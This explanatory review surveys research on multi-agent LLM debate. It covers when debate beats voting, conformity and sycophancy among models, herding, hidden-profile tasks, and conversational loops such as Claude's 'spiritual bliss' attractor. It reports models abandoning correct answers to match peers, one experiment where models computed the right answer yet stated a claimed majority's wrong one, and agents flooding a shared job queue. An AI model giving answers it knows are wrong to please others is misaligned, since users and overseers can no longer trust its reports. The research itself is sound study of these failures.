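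Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Debate Helps* that giving extra weight to some answers raises an agent's belief in the right answer only if that answer's share of the extra weight is larger than the agent's current belief in it. If an agent is 60% sure of the right answer, more than 60% of the extra weight must go to that answer for that belief to rise.

Other papers also identify conditions under which debate helps. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the average belief in the correct answer rises if agents attach confidence scores to their answers and those scores tend to be higher when the answers are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a rise when training makes agents' private criticism more accurate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites the martingale result alongside work by Hu and colleagues (2025),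 who used a different model of debate and proved conditions under which it beats a majority vote. None of this contradicts Choi and colleagues' proof, since the disagreement is about whether real agents behave as their model assumes.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to each other's reasoning or only to how many agents give each answer, using two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. They took debates in which at least one agent had been right and another wrong, and removed every stated answer from the agents' reasoning. They then showed an agent either correct reasoning or incorrect reasoning of the same length. On both test sets, each model's odds of answering correctly were, on average, at least seven times as high after correct reasoning as after incorrect reasoning. Each comparison used only 50 debates, but the models clearly responded to more than a count of answers.

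In a related test, three messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This is weaker evidence, because the messages named the answer they supported, and the agents may simply have conformed.

Choi and colleagues had themselves tried to make debate favour correct answers. When they let any agent that gave a right answer keep it for the rest of the debate, Qwen's score on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires knowing the correct answers, so they also tried nudging agents towards the majority's answer from the previous round. That raised Qwen's average over the seven test sets to 76.3% at best, just below the 76.9% it got from a vote with no debate.

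### Debate with different instructions

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blamed debate's failures on the goals given to debaters. A debater whose goal is to convince a judge benefits from winning even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues proved that such a contest can settle into a state where the messages carry no information about the right answer and neither debater gains by changing its approach. The judge then does no better than without the debate. This is a worst case, and they acknowledged that competitive debate had been informative in other experiments.

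Agents that seek consensus have a different problem. They may give up a disagreement that would have led the judge to the right answer.

Chen and colleagues proposed a collaborative debate instead. Each debater supports its claims with quotations, which a program checks against the source. It also looks for weaknesses in its own case, accepts the other debater's correct points and adds what the other missed. They debate only if their first answers differ, and a judge makes the final decision.

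The main task was to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake. Recall is the share of faulty responses that the method catches, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are faulty. The F1 score weights the two equally, and the F2 score gives more weight to recall. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | F2 | F1 |
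|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Vote | 81.5 | 74.3 |
| Competitive debate | 56.4 | 60.1 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 85.0 | 76.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 86.3 | 76.3 |

The gain in F2 does not seem to come from extra computing. At about 14,700 tokens per question, collaborative debate beat self-consistency with either model. A vote on repeated answers from both models levelled off at an F2 of about 82, even with 28 calls. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, collaborative debate kept a 2.6-point lead over the better single agent.

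However, F2 favours methods that flag many responses as faulty. If 60% of the responses were faulty, a method that flagged every response would score 88. On F1, the collaborative debate scored only 1.4 points higher than GPT-4o-mini alone.

The gain also depended on which models were paired. When GPT-4o-mini was paired with Mistral Small, a much weaker model at this task, collaborative debate scored an F2 of 79.2, three points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

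Results on maths were mixed. On GSM8K, a collaborative debate between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.6% with 16 calls, while self-consistency with Qwen alone scored 90.8%. On AIME problems, debate scored 20.0% and self-consistency 13.3%, a difference of only two problems in a set of 30.

### When each result holds

Like self-reflection, debate helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. The baseline here is a vote on the agents' first answers. Zhao and colleagues divided the questions into three groups: a share *v* on which the vote is right, a share *h* on which the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and a share *n* on which no agent is right. If debate corrects the answer on a share *r* of the second group, finds a right answer on a share *i* of the third and spoils a share *l* of the first, accuracy changes by *hr* + *ni* − *vl*.

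In one of their experiments, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions. A vote on the first answers was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one copy was right 84.0% of the time, so *h* was 11.7%. Five rounds of debate, with a judge to break ties, raised accuracy to 76.3%. When OLMo-3-7B agents answered a set of maths problems, the vote missed a right answer that at least one agent had given on 3.3% to 6.3% of the problems, but debate lowered accuracy.

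Voting is therefore hard to beat when the right answer is usually the most common one, as with the simple sums, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The same is true when agents cannot tell good reasoning from bad. Zhao and colleagues found no gain over a vote when Qwen2.5-3B agents debated, but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. Debate helps more when a minority has the right answer and can give reasons the others can check. Zhang and colleagues found that debates between different models gave better results, probably because the models could make up for one another's weaknesses.

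These conditions may explain why debate sometimes does better than a vote even when both use a similar amount of computation. Zhao and colleagues compared plain debates among four agents with a vote on twenty independent answers. Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with the vote, while OLMo-3-7B averaged 60.1% with debate and 58.2% with the vote. OLMo did better with debate on graduate-level science questions and on accounting, but worse on both sets of maths problems.

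Most of debate's advantage with Qwen came from one set of 60 morality questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. In five later runs, plain debate averaged 67.7% on the same questions, so the original gap may not be reliable. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the vote.

The single agent's advantage in Tran and Kiela's tests applies to questions that one model can read in full and has enough tokens to work through. The advantage may well extend to stronger models. When Tran and Kiela removed the token limit and tried successive versions of Gemini, both the single agent and the chain did better with newer versions, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. They did not repeat this test with debate.

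Researchers still don't routinely compare methods using equal amounts of computation. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, found that most researchers had settled on much the same design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. It left benchmarks that account for computation to future work.

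## Why do groups of models settle on wrong answers?

Suppose two of three agents give the same wrong answer to a question, and the third answers correctly but switches to the wrong answer after one exchange. The third agent may have deferred to the majority. Training may also have made it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to give in to whoever disagrees with it. Or all three agents may be prone to the same mistake because they learned from similar text, in which case the third agent's first answer was probably luck.

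These explanations make different predictions. An agent that defers to the majority should give way more often when more agents oppose it. A sycophantic agent should often give way to just one, but less often if a developer makes it less agreeable. Agents that share an error should make it before reading one another's messages. A real group can show all three patterns at once, and sycophancy is especially hard to distinguish from deference to the majority.

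Models may also change their answers simply because the prompt contains extra text, whatever its content. To allow for this, *The Cost of Consensus* compared debates with a control in which the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems.

### How a repeated answer comes to dominate

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) models debate mathematically. In this account, a language model reads a question, infers an idea behind it, called a latent concept, and writes an answer that expresses that idea. In the puzzle about the two circles, one idea is that circle A turns only as many times as its circumference fits along B's edge. Another is that A makes an extra turn by travelling around B.

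When the model also reads *n* responses from a debate, the weight it gives to an idea θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response *n* | θ).

A model working alone would use only the first two factors. Each of the others is the probability of a particular response if θ were the right idea. Estornell and Liu call the product of these probabilities the skew caused by the other agents.

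For example, an agent that has read only the question might favour the right idea by 4 to 1. If every wrong response it then reads is twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one, each of them halves those odds.

| Wrong responses read | Odds, right to wrong | Belief in the right idea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
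| 5 | 1 to 8 | 11% |

In the model by Choi and colleagues, each answer only adds one to a running total, and the average belief stays the same. This formula multiplies the responses, so a few weak ones can overturn a strong first impression. It also treats every response as separate evidence, so if five copies of one model make the same mistake, it counts five times, although five copies provide little more evidence than one.

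In this model, a good argument can still outweigh several wrong responses. If one response explains the extra turn so clearly that it is twenty times as likely under the right idea as under the wrong one, an agent that reads it alongside five wrong responses will give the right idea a probability of 71%. With ten wrong responses, that probability falls to 7%.

Estornell and Liu proved that as a group of copies of one model grows, the chance that another round changes the idea the agents find most likely approaches zero. They also proved that if more and more responses point to the same idea as the group grows, the next response comes to depend on that idea alone and no longer on the question.

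They also defined a model as having a misconception if it rates a particular wrong idea as a better explanation than the right one for more than half of the questions that stem from the right idea. They proved that the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more of its agents share the same misconception.

Discussion does not remove a misconception that most agents share, because the misconception affects how they read each other's answers as well as what they write. An agent with the misconception already associates the wrong idea with the question, and the others' answers then seem to confirm it. If most agents had learned from the same web pages the false claim that Stephen Bourne wrote Bash, they would treat a draft that repeated it as a second source. Estornell and Liu doubted that adding other models would help much, since developers train most models on similar data.

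The theorems about growing groups describe what happens as the number of agents or similar responses goes to infinity, but most debates have two to five agents. The theorems also assume that a model's reply depends only on the idea it has inferred, not on the exact words it has read.

### When weak and strong models debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three models with different abilities, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All three models are now old and far behind current ones. Each group answered 100 questions from each test set, debated for two rounds and took a majority vote. They ran everything with five random seeds and compared the final vote with a vote on the first answers. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for some of the groups.

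| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

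After debate, all ten groups tested did worse on CommonsenseQA and seven did worse on MMLU, while six did better on GSM8K. Many of these changes are no larger than the margin of error, but the fall from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU is too large to be chance. On their own, Llama got 55.6% of the MMLU questions right and Mistral got 34.0%, so this group scored below its weakest member. Random guessing would score 25%. Scores that low might partly reflect answers that the program failed to extract, a problem Choi and colleagues found in some earlier debates.

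Agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They abandoned more right answers in the second round than in the first, so agents that had resisted at the start often gave in later.

An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it, and less likely as more agreed. We would expect this if agents defer to the majority. But an agent that was alone in being right may also have guessed, and so had little reason to defend its answer.

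### How many right answers a wrong majority can overturn

Researchers can measure deference directly by writing the other agents' answers themselves. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues did this by adapting Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often gave up a correct judgement when everyone else in the room contradicted them. They found that models conform. Weng and colleagues found the same that year in their study introducing BenchForm, a benchmark for conformity among language models.

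In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) reproduced those results with 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then saw it again with a note that other models had given a different answer. Besides MMLU, they used GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without answer options. The table gives the share of initially right answers that models changed to the wrong answer in the note.

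| What the other models said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave it, but one gave the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave it | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All four gave it and said they were certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All four gave it with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When all four peers gave the same answer, between 84% and 89% of the answers that models abandoned changed to the peers' answer, so the models were not simply confused by the extra text.

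On MMLU, one peer had about half the effect of four. So models gave in to a single peer fairly often, which would fit sycophancy, and to a larger group more often, which would fit deference. Both results would also fit a model that treats each peer as evidence.

Lucky guesses explain part of the effect, so Hussain and Nielbo looked only at right answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. When four peers contradicted it, the model still gave up 14.7% of those answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

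On MMLU, models gave up between 1.8% and 83.7% of their right answers when faced with a unanimous group, depending on the model. More accurate models resisted better, but larger ones did not. Models also conformed much less in subjects where they were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 across MMLU's 57 subjects. On SimpleQA, they gave way most often when the answer was a number or a date. Hussain and Nielbo concluded that models conform most when they cannot check an answer for themselves.

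Conformity can also correct mistakes. On MMLU, when four peers agreed on the right answer, models that had been wrong switched to it about 60% of the time, far more often than wrong peers overturned a right answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found that, compared with a mixed group, unanimously wrong peers increased harmful changes much more than unanimously right peers increased helpful ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the MMLU result, because it measures the increase over a mixed group rather than the total rate of switching. A model could correct many of its mistakes after reading a mixed group, which would leave fewer for a unanimous group to correct.

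The evidence on confidence is also mixed. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, peers who said they were certain were less persuasive than peers who just gave an answer. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) found that agents changed their answers most often when they were unsure of themselves and saw the others as confident. Both findings may be right, because an agent can seem confident without saying that it is.

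### Are the agents just being agreeable?

Du and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had made their debating models agreeable. People rate a model's responses during this training, and they may prefer responses that agree with them. The model could learn to agree and carry that habit into conversations with other models.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, looked for sycophancy in debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They defined it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. Of the debates in which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, they counted how many ended without every agent giving the right answer. They called this outcome disagreement collapse.

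With two Llama agents on CommonsenseQA, 86.4% of such debates collapsed, compared with 49.4% with three. Debates that end with the agents still disagreeing also count as collapses, so these rates are less bad than they sound. Overall accuracy with two Llama agents was 83.7%, just over one percentage point below that of a single Llama.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the debates and scored how much each agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself. On CommonsenseQA, agents with higher scores were much more likely to abandon right answers, with a correlation of 0.90 across groups. Part of that correlation probably comes from the scoring method, since an agent that drops a right answer for another agent's wrong one will tend to be scored as echoing.

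A better test is to change how agreeable the agents are. Yao and colleagues wrote eight versions of the debaters' instructions, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that values harmony over accuracy. With two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%, and was lowest with two peacemakers. The largest difference in any group was 5.9 points, on a harder version of MMLU. Agreeableness lowers accuracy, but these instructions changed accuracy less than one would expect if agreeableness were the main cause of wrong answers. However, the instructions may have had little effect on habits that the models learned in training.

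People's survey answers about politics become less partisan when they are paid for being correct. Wynn and colleagues tried a similar incentive with agents, telling them that they would receive a payoff of one for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that their goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce how often the agents abandoned right answers, and in many cases they did so more often. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so this is a weak test of what an agent trained with different rewards would do.

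A model's written reasoning can give a more direct clue. *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One*, from the newsletter alphasignalai, describes an experiment in which a model had to solve a problem while its prompt claimed that several named auditors had agreed on a wrong answer. Models could work out the right answer and then give the auditors' answer instead. A model that does this has not been persuaded, so agreeableness or deference is a better explanation than a shared error. However, the auditors existed only in the prompt, and models might behave differently in a live exchange.

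### Identical models make identical choices

Agents built on the same model can agree without influencing one another at all. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples from experiments with Claude models:

- Thirty agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch of the code with exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
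- Agents in a writing workshop could choose any subject, but several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When a group of agents each had to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.
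- Agents that shared a computing system with limited capacity all started checking the queue about 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Many of the cases that Anthropic calls failures of conformity happen because the agents are alike, not because they change their minds to match a majority. Agents that start at the same moment and choose the same name do so because they have the same model, the same instructions and much the same context. In the job queue, the choice might have been reasonable for one agent, but it became harmful because every agent made it.

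When most agents make the same error, a vote offers little protection, and a debate would begin with a majority in favour of the wrong answer. Anthropic acknowledges that agents with different histories and different underlying models should vary more.

Shehata and Li (2026) found something similar in 36 experiments with groups working on research, conversation and programming tasks. When closely related models dominated a group, adding more agents to check the logic made wrong solutions more stable rather than making right ones more likely. Estornell and Liu's theorem about identical agents predicts roughly this result.

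In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction could magnify an individual model's bias, reverse it or create a new one, depending on the size of the group.

### Herding without a conversation

An experiment with songs separates influence from shared taste more cleanly. In 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They divided the participants into separate "worlds". In some worlds people could see how often others had downloaded each song, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

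*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 13 language models. The agents acted one after another and exchanged no messages. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one world, the agents could not see earlier choices. In eight others, they saw how many recommendations each song had, and in another eight, they also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

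In one experiment, agents chose songs in several separate groups, or "worlds". All the agents in a run used the same model, so their shared taste should have produced the same hits in every world. It did when the agents could not see how many others had chosen each song, but when they could, different worlds ended up with different favourites. In all 13 models tested, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who had seen no counts did. The agents gave no reasons for their choices, so later agents seem to have followed earlier ones largely out of deference.

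Hashemi and colleagues also measured how far recommendations moved from those of the independent agents. On average, the models' choices moved about nine times as far as people's had when the list was in random order, and four times as far when it was sorted by popularity. People also tended to recover, with later downloads matching the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of the 16 human worlds. With sorted lists, the models showed almost no such improvement on average.

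The comparison with humans is only rough because, among other differences, people listened to the songs while the models read the lyrics. Song recommendations also have no right answer, so the experiment shows how an early chance event can lead to a lasting majority, but not how often that majority would be wrong about a fact.

More capable models herded less. With sorted lists, GPT-5 moved about as far from its independent choices as people had from theirs, while the small model Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. But groups that herded less were not reliably better at correcting themselves afterwards.

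When an answer can be checked, agents may influence each other towards the truth. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On maths questions, communication made the groups more accurate, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, which can't be checked this way, the groups often drifted to the political right. This fits Hussain and Nielbo's finding that models conform less in subjects where they are usually correct.

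### When only one agent knows the decisive fact

In all of these experiments, each agent had all the information it needed to answer, but in many real tasks different agents hold different information. Psychologists study this situation with "hidden profiles", in which the facts known to everyone point to the wrong choice, while the facts that point to the right one are spread among individual members.

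For example, four agents might have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each also knows one strength of candidate B that nobody else knows. Each agent therefore knows more strengths of A than of B, but together they know four strengths of B and only three of A.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes of this kind of task with each of several of its own models. In each episode, a group of four agents discussed two options in a decision about hiring, investment or buying property, then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case.

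The models could therefore make the decision, but most groups failed to bring the facts together. The low scores are less surprising given that a group succeeded only if the better option won a majority, which meant at least three of the four votes. Agents voting at random would reach that 31% of the time. Even so, most of these groups gained little or nothing from having four agents' information.

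Anthropic compared the result to human groups, where people mostly discuss what everyone already knows. A member who knows something the others don't either never mentions it or drops it once the others agree. The published scores don't show how often the agents did each of these. The discussion mostly failed to correct the error and doesn't seem to have created it, since the facts that all the agents shared already favoured the wrong option.

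Making the agents more sceptical would not solve this. In a hidden profile, three agents have to believe a fact that only the fourth can report, even though it goes against everything they agree on. More sceptical agents would be more likely to dismiss it. But Anthropic found in a separate experiment that agents which trust every report do badly when one of their sources lies. Anthropic concluded that no single level of trust can fix both problems, because improving one makes the other worse.

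Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off using an existing prompt that asks models to reflect before they settle on an answer. With the prompt, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU when the other agents were wrong, but they also accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections when the other agents were right. Scepticism towards others helps even less when every agent makes the same error, because no agent offers a better answer.

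## Why do long conversations between models loop or drift?

A conversation between models can fail without producing a wrong answer, as the agents may repeat the same messages or drift so far from the task that they never answer. Part of the cause is the software that runs them. In a simple set-up, the program calls the agents in turn, and each has to write something even if there is nothing left to say.

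### Agents that kept saying thank you

In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) had pairs of GPT-3.5 agents work through tasks without a person taking part. One agent played a user who gave instructions, and the other played an assistant who carried them out. In one task, a "stock trader" told a "Python programmer" step by step how to build a trading program.

In some of these conversations, the assistant started giving the instructions and the user followed them. Assistants also repeated an instruction instead of carrying it out, or promised to do something and then didn't. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye over and over. A few wrote that they were stuck in a loop but carried on. Li and colleagues did not report how often each fault occurred.

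They noticed that questions from the assistant could contribute to the agents swapping roles. This makes sense because the agent playing the user was the same model, which had been trained to answer questions.

Li and colleagues instructed the agents never to swap roles, and instructed the user agent to write a fixed marker when the task was done. The program ended the conversation when the marker appeared, if the assistant agent gave an instruction, if the user agent gave none for three rounds, if either agent reached the model's length limit, or after 40 messages. The researchers did not compare conversations with and without these rules, so the rules' effect is unknown. CAMEL-AI's later documentation still lists guards against role-swapping and infinite loops among the system's features.

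### How often do agents repeat themselves?

Cemri and colleagues (2025) included faults like these in MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, with separate labels for repeating a step, not recognising that the task is complete, and stopping too early. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the taxonomy to classify the failures of agents carrying out investigations. It lists step repetition at 15.7%, missed stopping points at 12.4% and premature stopping at 6.2%. These appear to be shares of all the faults found, not of all runs, since repetition occurred in far more than 15.7% of runs.

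Some repetition is a normal part of exploring a problem, such as rerunning a test after changing the code. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, agents repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Stopping every agent that repeated a step would have interrupted most of the successful runs.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, requires agents to share a process, and does not arise when each agent keeps its own context. But an agent can repeat itself even without a shared process. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts and a lasting memory. When they told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to emails it had already answered, because nobody had specified when to stop. They first told it to devise its own way of tracking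 replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

The agents in these examples were given tasks. Anthropic also tested what two copies of Claude Opus 4 would do without one, and in May 2025 described the results in the model's system card, a report on its testing.

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

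Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

In automated safety tests that gave Claude a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended with phrases from Zen Buddhism.

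Later Claude models settled on other subjects. Each model in the table had 200 conversations with a copy of itself. The table comes from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* and *Section 7*, two pages of a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
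| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The figure for Opus 4 is much lower than the 90% to 100% in its own system card. The newer figure probably counts each conversation under one main topic, while the older one included every conversation that touched on the subject. According to the same summary's *Overview*, 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent loops about being unable to conclude.

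### Do other models do this?

Other companies' models also have characteristic end states. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, aryaj (2026) had two copies of the same model talk to each other for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures, while copies of Grok ended up producing word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others.

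When aryaj had two copies of GPT-5.2 talk to each other about climbing, both acted as assistants, with no user to help. Each offered the other advice and asked about its level and goals, but neither climbed, so they had little to say in reply. The conversation narrowed to how gyms grade their routes, and the copies ended up repeatedly sending each other "Grades are local".

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured the drift in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They turned each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its content, then subtracted the average for that topic. The remaining values reflected differences between the models more than between the topics.

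Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns, and each model's responses drifted towards a region characteristic of that model. The regions were distinct. For every model, the squared distance between its final responses and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own final responses. Models still drifted to separate regions when Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing sides with neutral roles.

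Different models influenced each other to different degrees. Ko and Geiping scored a model 0 if it ended up no closer to its partner's usual region than when it debated itself, and 1 if it moved the whole way in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27. Some of this movement could be chance, because responses vary from run to run. But Haiku's partners also commented more on the conversation itself, a habit they picked up from Haiku.

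### How a small bias could grow

The most common explanation is feedback. Suppose two copies of a model are talking, and the model's replies tend to be slightly warmer than the messages they answer. Agent 1 writes something friendly, Agent 2 replies a little more warmly, and Agent 1 answers more warmly still. A person might change the subject, but both copies have the same bias, so each reply pushes the conversation further in the same direction.

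In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander (2025) proposed this explanation for Claude's spiritual conversations. He compared them to passing a picture repeatedly through an AI image generator, which can exaggerate a small bias until the picture becomes a caricature.

If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, for example, the conversation would be about twice as warm after 7 replies and 17 times as warm after 30. This may explain why a bias barely noticeable in one answer can dominate a long exchange.

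But warmth can't increase forever, so it is more realistic to assume that each model tends towards a particular tone and that each reply closes a tenth of the remaining gap. About 48% of the gap would then be left after 7 replies, and 4% after 30. This version fits Ko and Geiping's results better, because the models did not keep taking more extreme positions. Without assigned sides, each settled at its own level of support for the statements under debate. When sides were assigned, some models softened, some GPT debaters told to oppose a statement came to support it, and Grok kept its position.

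Feedback can also cause loops. An agent's prompt usually contains the earlier conversation, and a language model continues the patterns it finds there. Once a farewell has appeared ten times, another farewell is a likely continuation. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which repeatedly paraphrasing a text led to a stable cycle between two versions. A model can therefore loop on its own output, so some of these loops may not be caused by conversation between agents.

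The gradual drift and the influence between different models are consistent with feedback but don't rule out other causes. A more direct test would be to replace one agent's messages with neutral ones partway through the conversation and check whether the other agent stops drifting.

### Other explanations

Another theory is that a long conversation between two AIs is so unlike a model's training as an assistant that the model falls back on what it learned earlier, when it was trained only to continue text. aryaj examined this using versions of OLMo saved at different stages of training.

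Early in its training as an assistant, OLMo repeated offers of help. At one later point in that stage, all five conversations became exact repetitions. The conversations became more varied after OLMo's version of a common next step, training on people's preferences between answers. They then included programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in reinforcement learning, four of the five turned into short, meditative exchanges. Conversations between the finished models did not all end up in the same state.

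These results are evidence against the idea that the models simply return to earlier behaviour, since stock phrases such as "I'm here to assist" come from assistant training. They also suggest that each stage of training can change where conversations end up, although five conversations per version is a small sample.

Ko and Geiping discuss the related idea that training defines the assistant's character only loosely. Without a person to respond to, the model may settle into whichever version of that character its training reinforced most. Feedback could still play a part, with training setting the direction of the drift and feedback determining how far it goes.

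### What stops a conversation from looping?

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of turns. Li and colleagues set a limit of 40 messages, mainly to control costs, which grow with the square of the conversation's length because the agents reread the whole conversation before each new message. If all messages are equally long, the agents reread a total of 780 messages over a 40-message conversation and 190 over a 20-message one.

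A limit on conversation length eventually stops a loop, but it can also cut off useful work, and it doesn't prevent drift before the limit is reached. For example, most of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 had already turned spiritual by turn 30.

Letting the agents stop seems to help more. When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end their conversation, they did so after about 7 turns on average, usually after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before the spiritual exchanges began. They may still have been as prone to drift, but they stopped before it went very far.

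Agents may keep exchanging messages even after they recognise that a conversation is over if they have no way to leave it. In one of aryaj's conversations, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 agreed that they had finished and said goodbye. The program kept calling them, so they exchanged blank messages until one remarked that the silence had become a loop too.

Agents can also misjudge when they are finished, and MAST has labels for stopping too early and too late. A stopping rule is more reliable if software can check it, as it can with the rule that the email agent should answer only unread messages. In a debate, a separate judge can decide when to stop. Liang and colleagues got better translations this way than by running the debate for a fixed number of rounds.

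Giving the agents a task probably helps, but the evidence is weaker. Claude Opus 4 reached the spiritual state in most of the free conversations but only about 13% of the safety tests. But in the safety tests it was talking to an auditor instead of a copy of itself, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

In the climbing conversation, giving GPT-5.2 a subject was not enough to keep it out of a loop. aryaj also tried a prompt that prohibited nine things, including designing systems, writing code and discussing how AIs think. The copies began by chatting about being busy but dissatisfied, and by turn 22 they were building a decision procedure. When aryaj combined the prohibitions with the subject of climbing, the copies stayed on climbing in all three runs, though they analysed it in great technical detail.

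Asking one copy to play a human user did not solve the problem either. Two copies of Grok started with a spreadsheet question and ended by writing in capitals about fantasy football and video games. Two copies of Claude said goodbye repeatedly and exchanged heart emoji. A real person can notice a loop and change the instructions, but this takes work. Shapira and colleagues needed several days of revisions before their agents handled email properly.

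## How can a group keep useful disagreement?

Limiting turns can end a loop, but agents can agree on a wrong answer in a single exchange. They may share a mistake from the start, defer to a majority, or give way to whoever disagrees with them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing which agents take part, what each agent reads, how much each answer counts and how the models are trained. Most of these defences target only one cause of false agreement. Hiding the agents' names, for instance, may reduce deference but cannot correct a mistake that every agent makes.

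### Different models in one group

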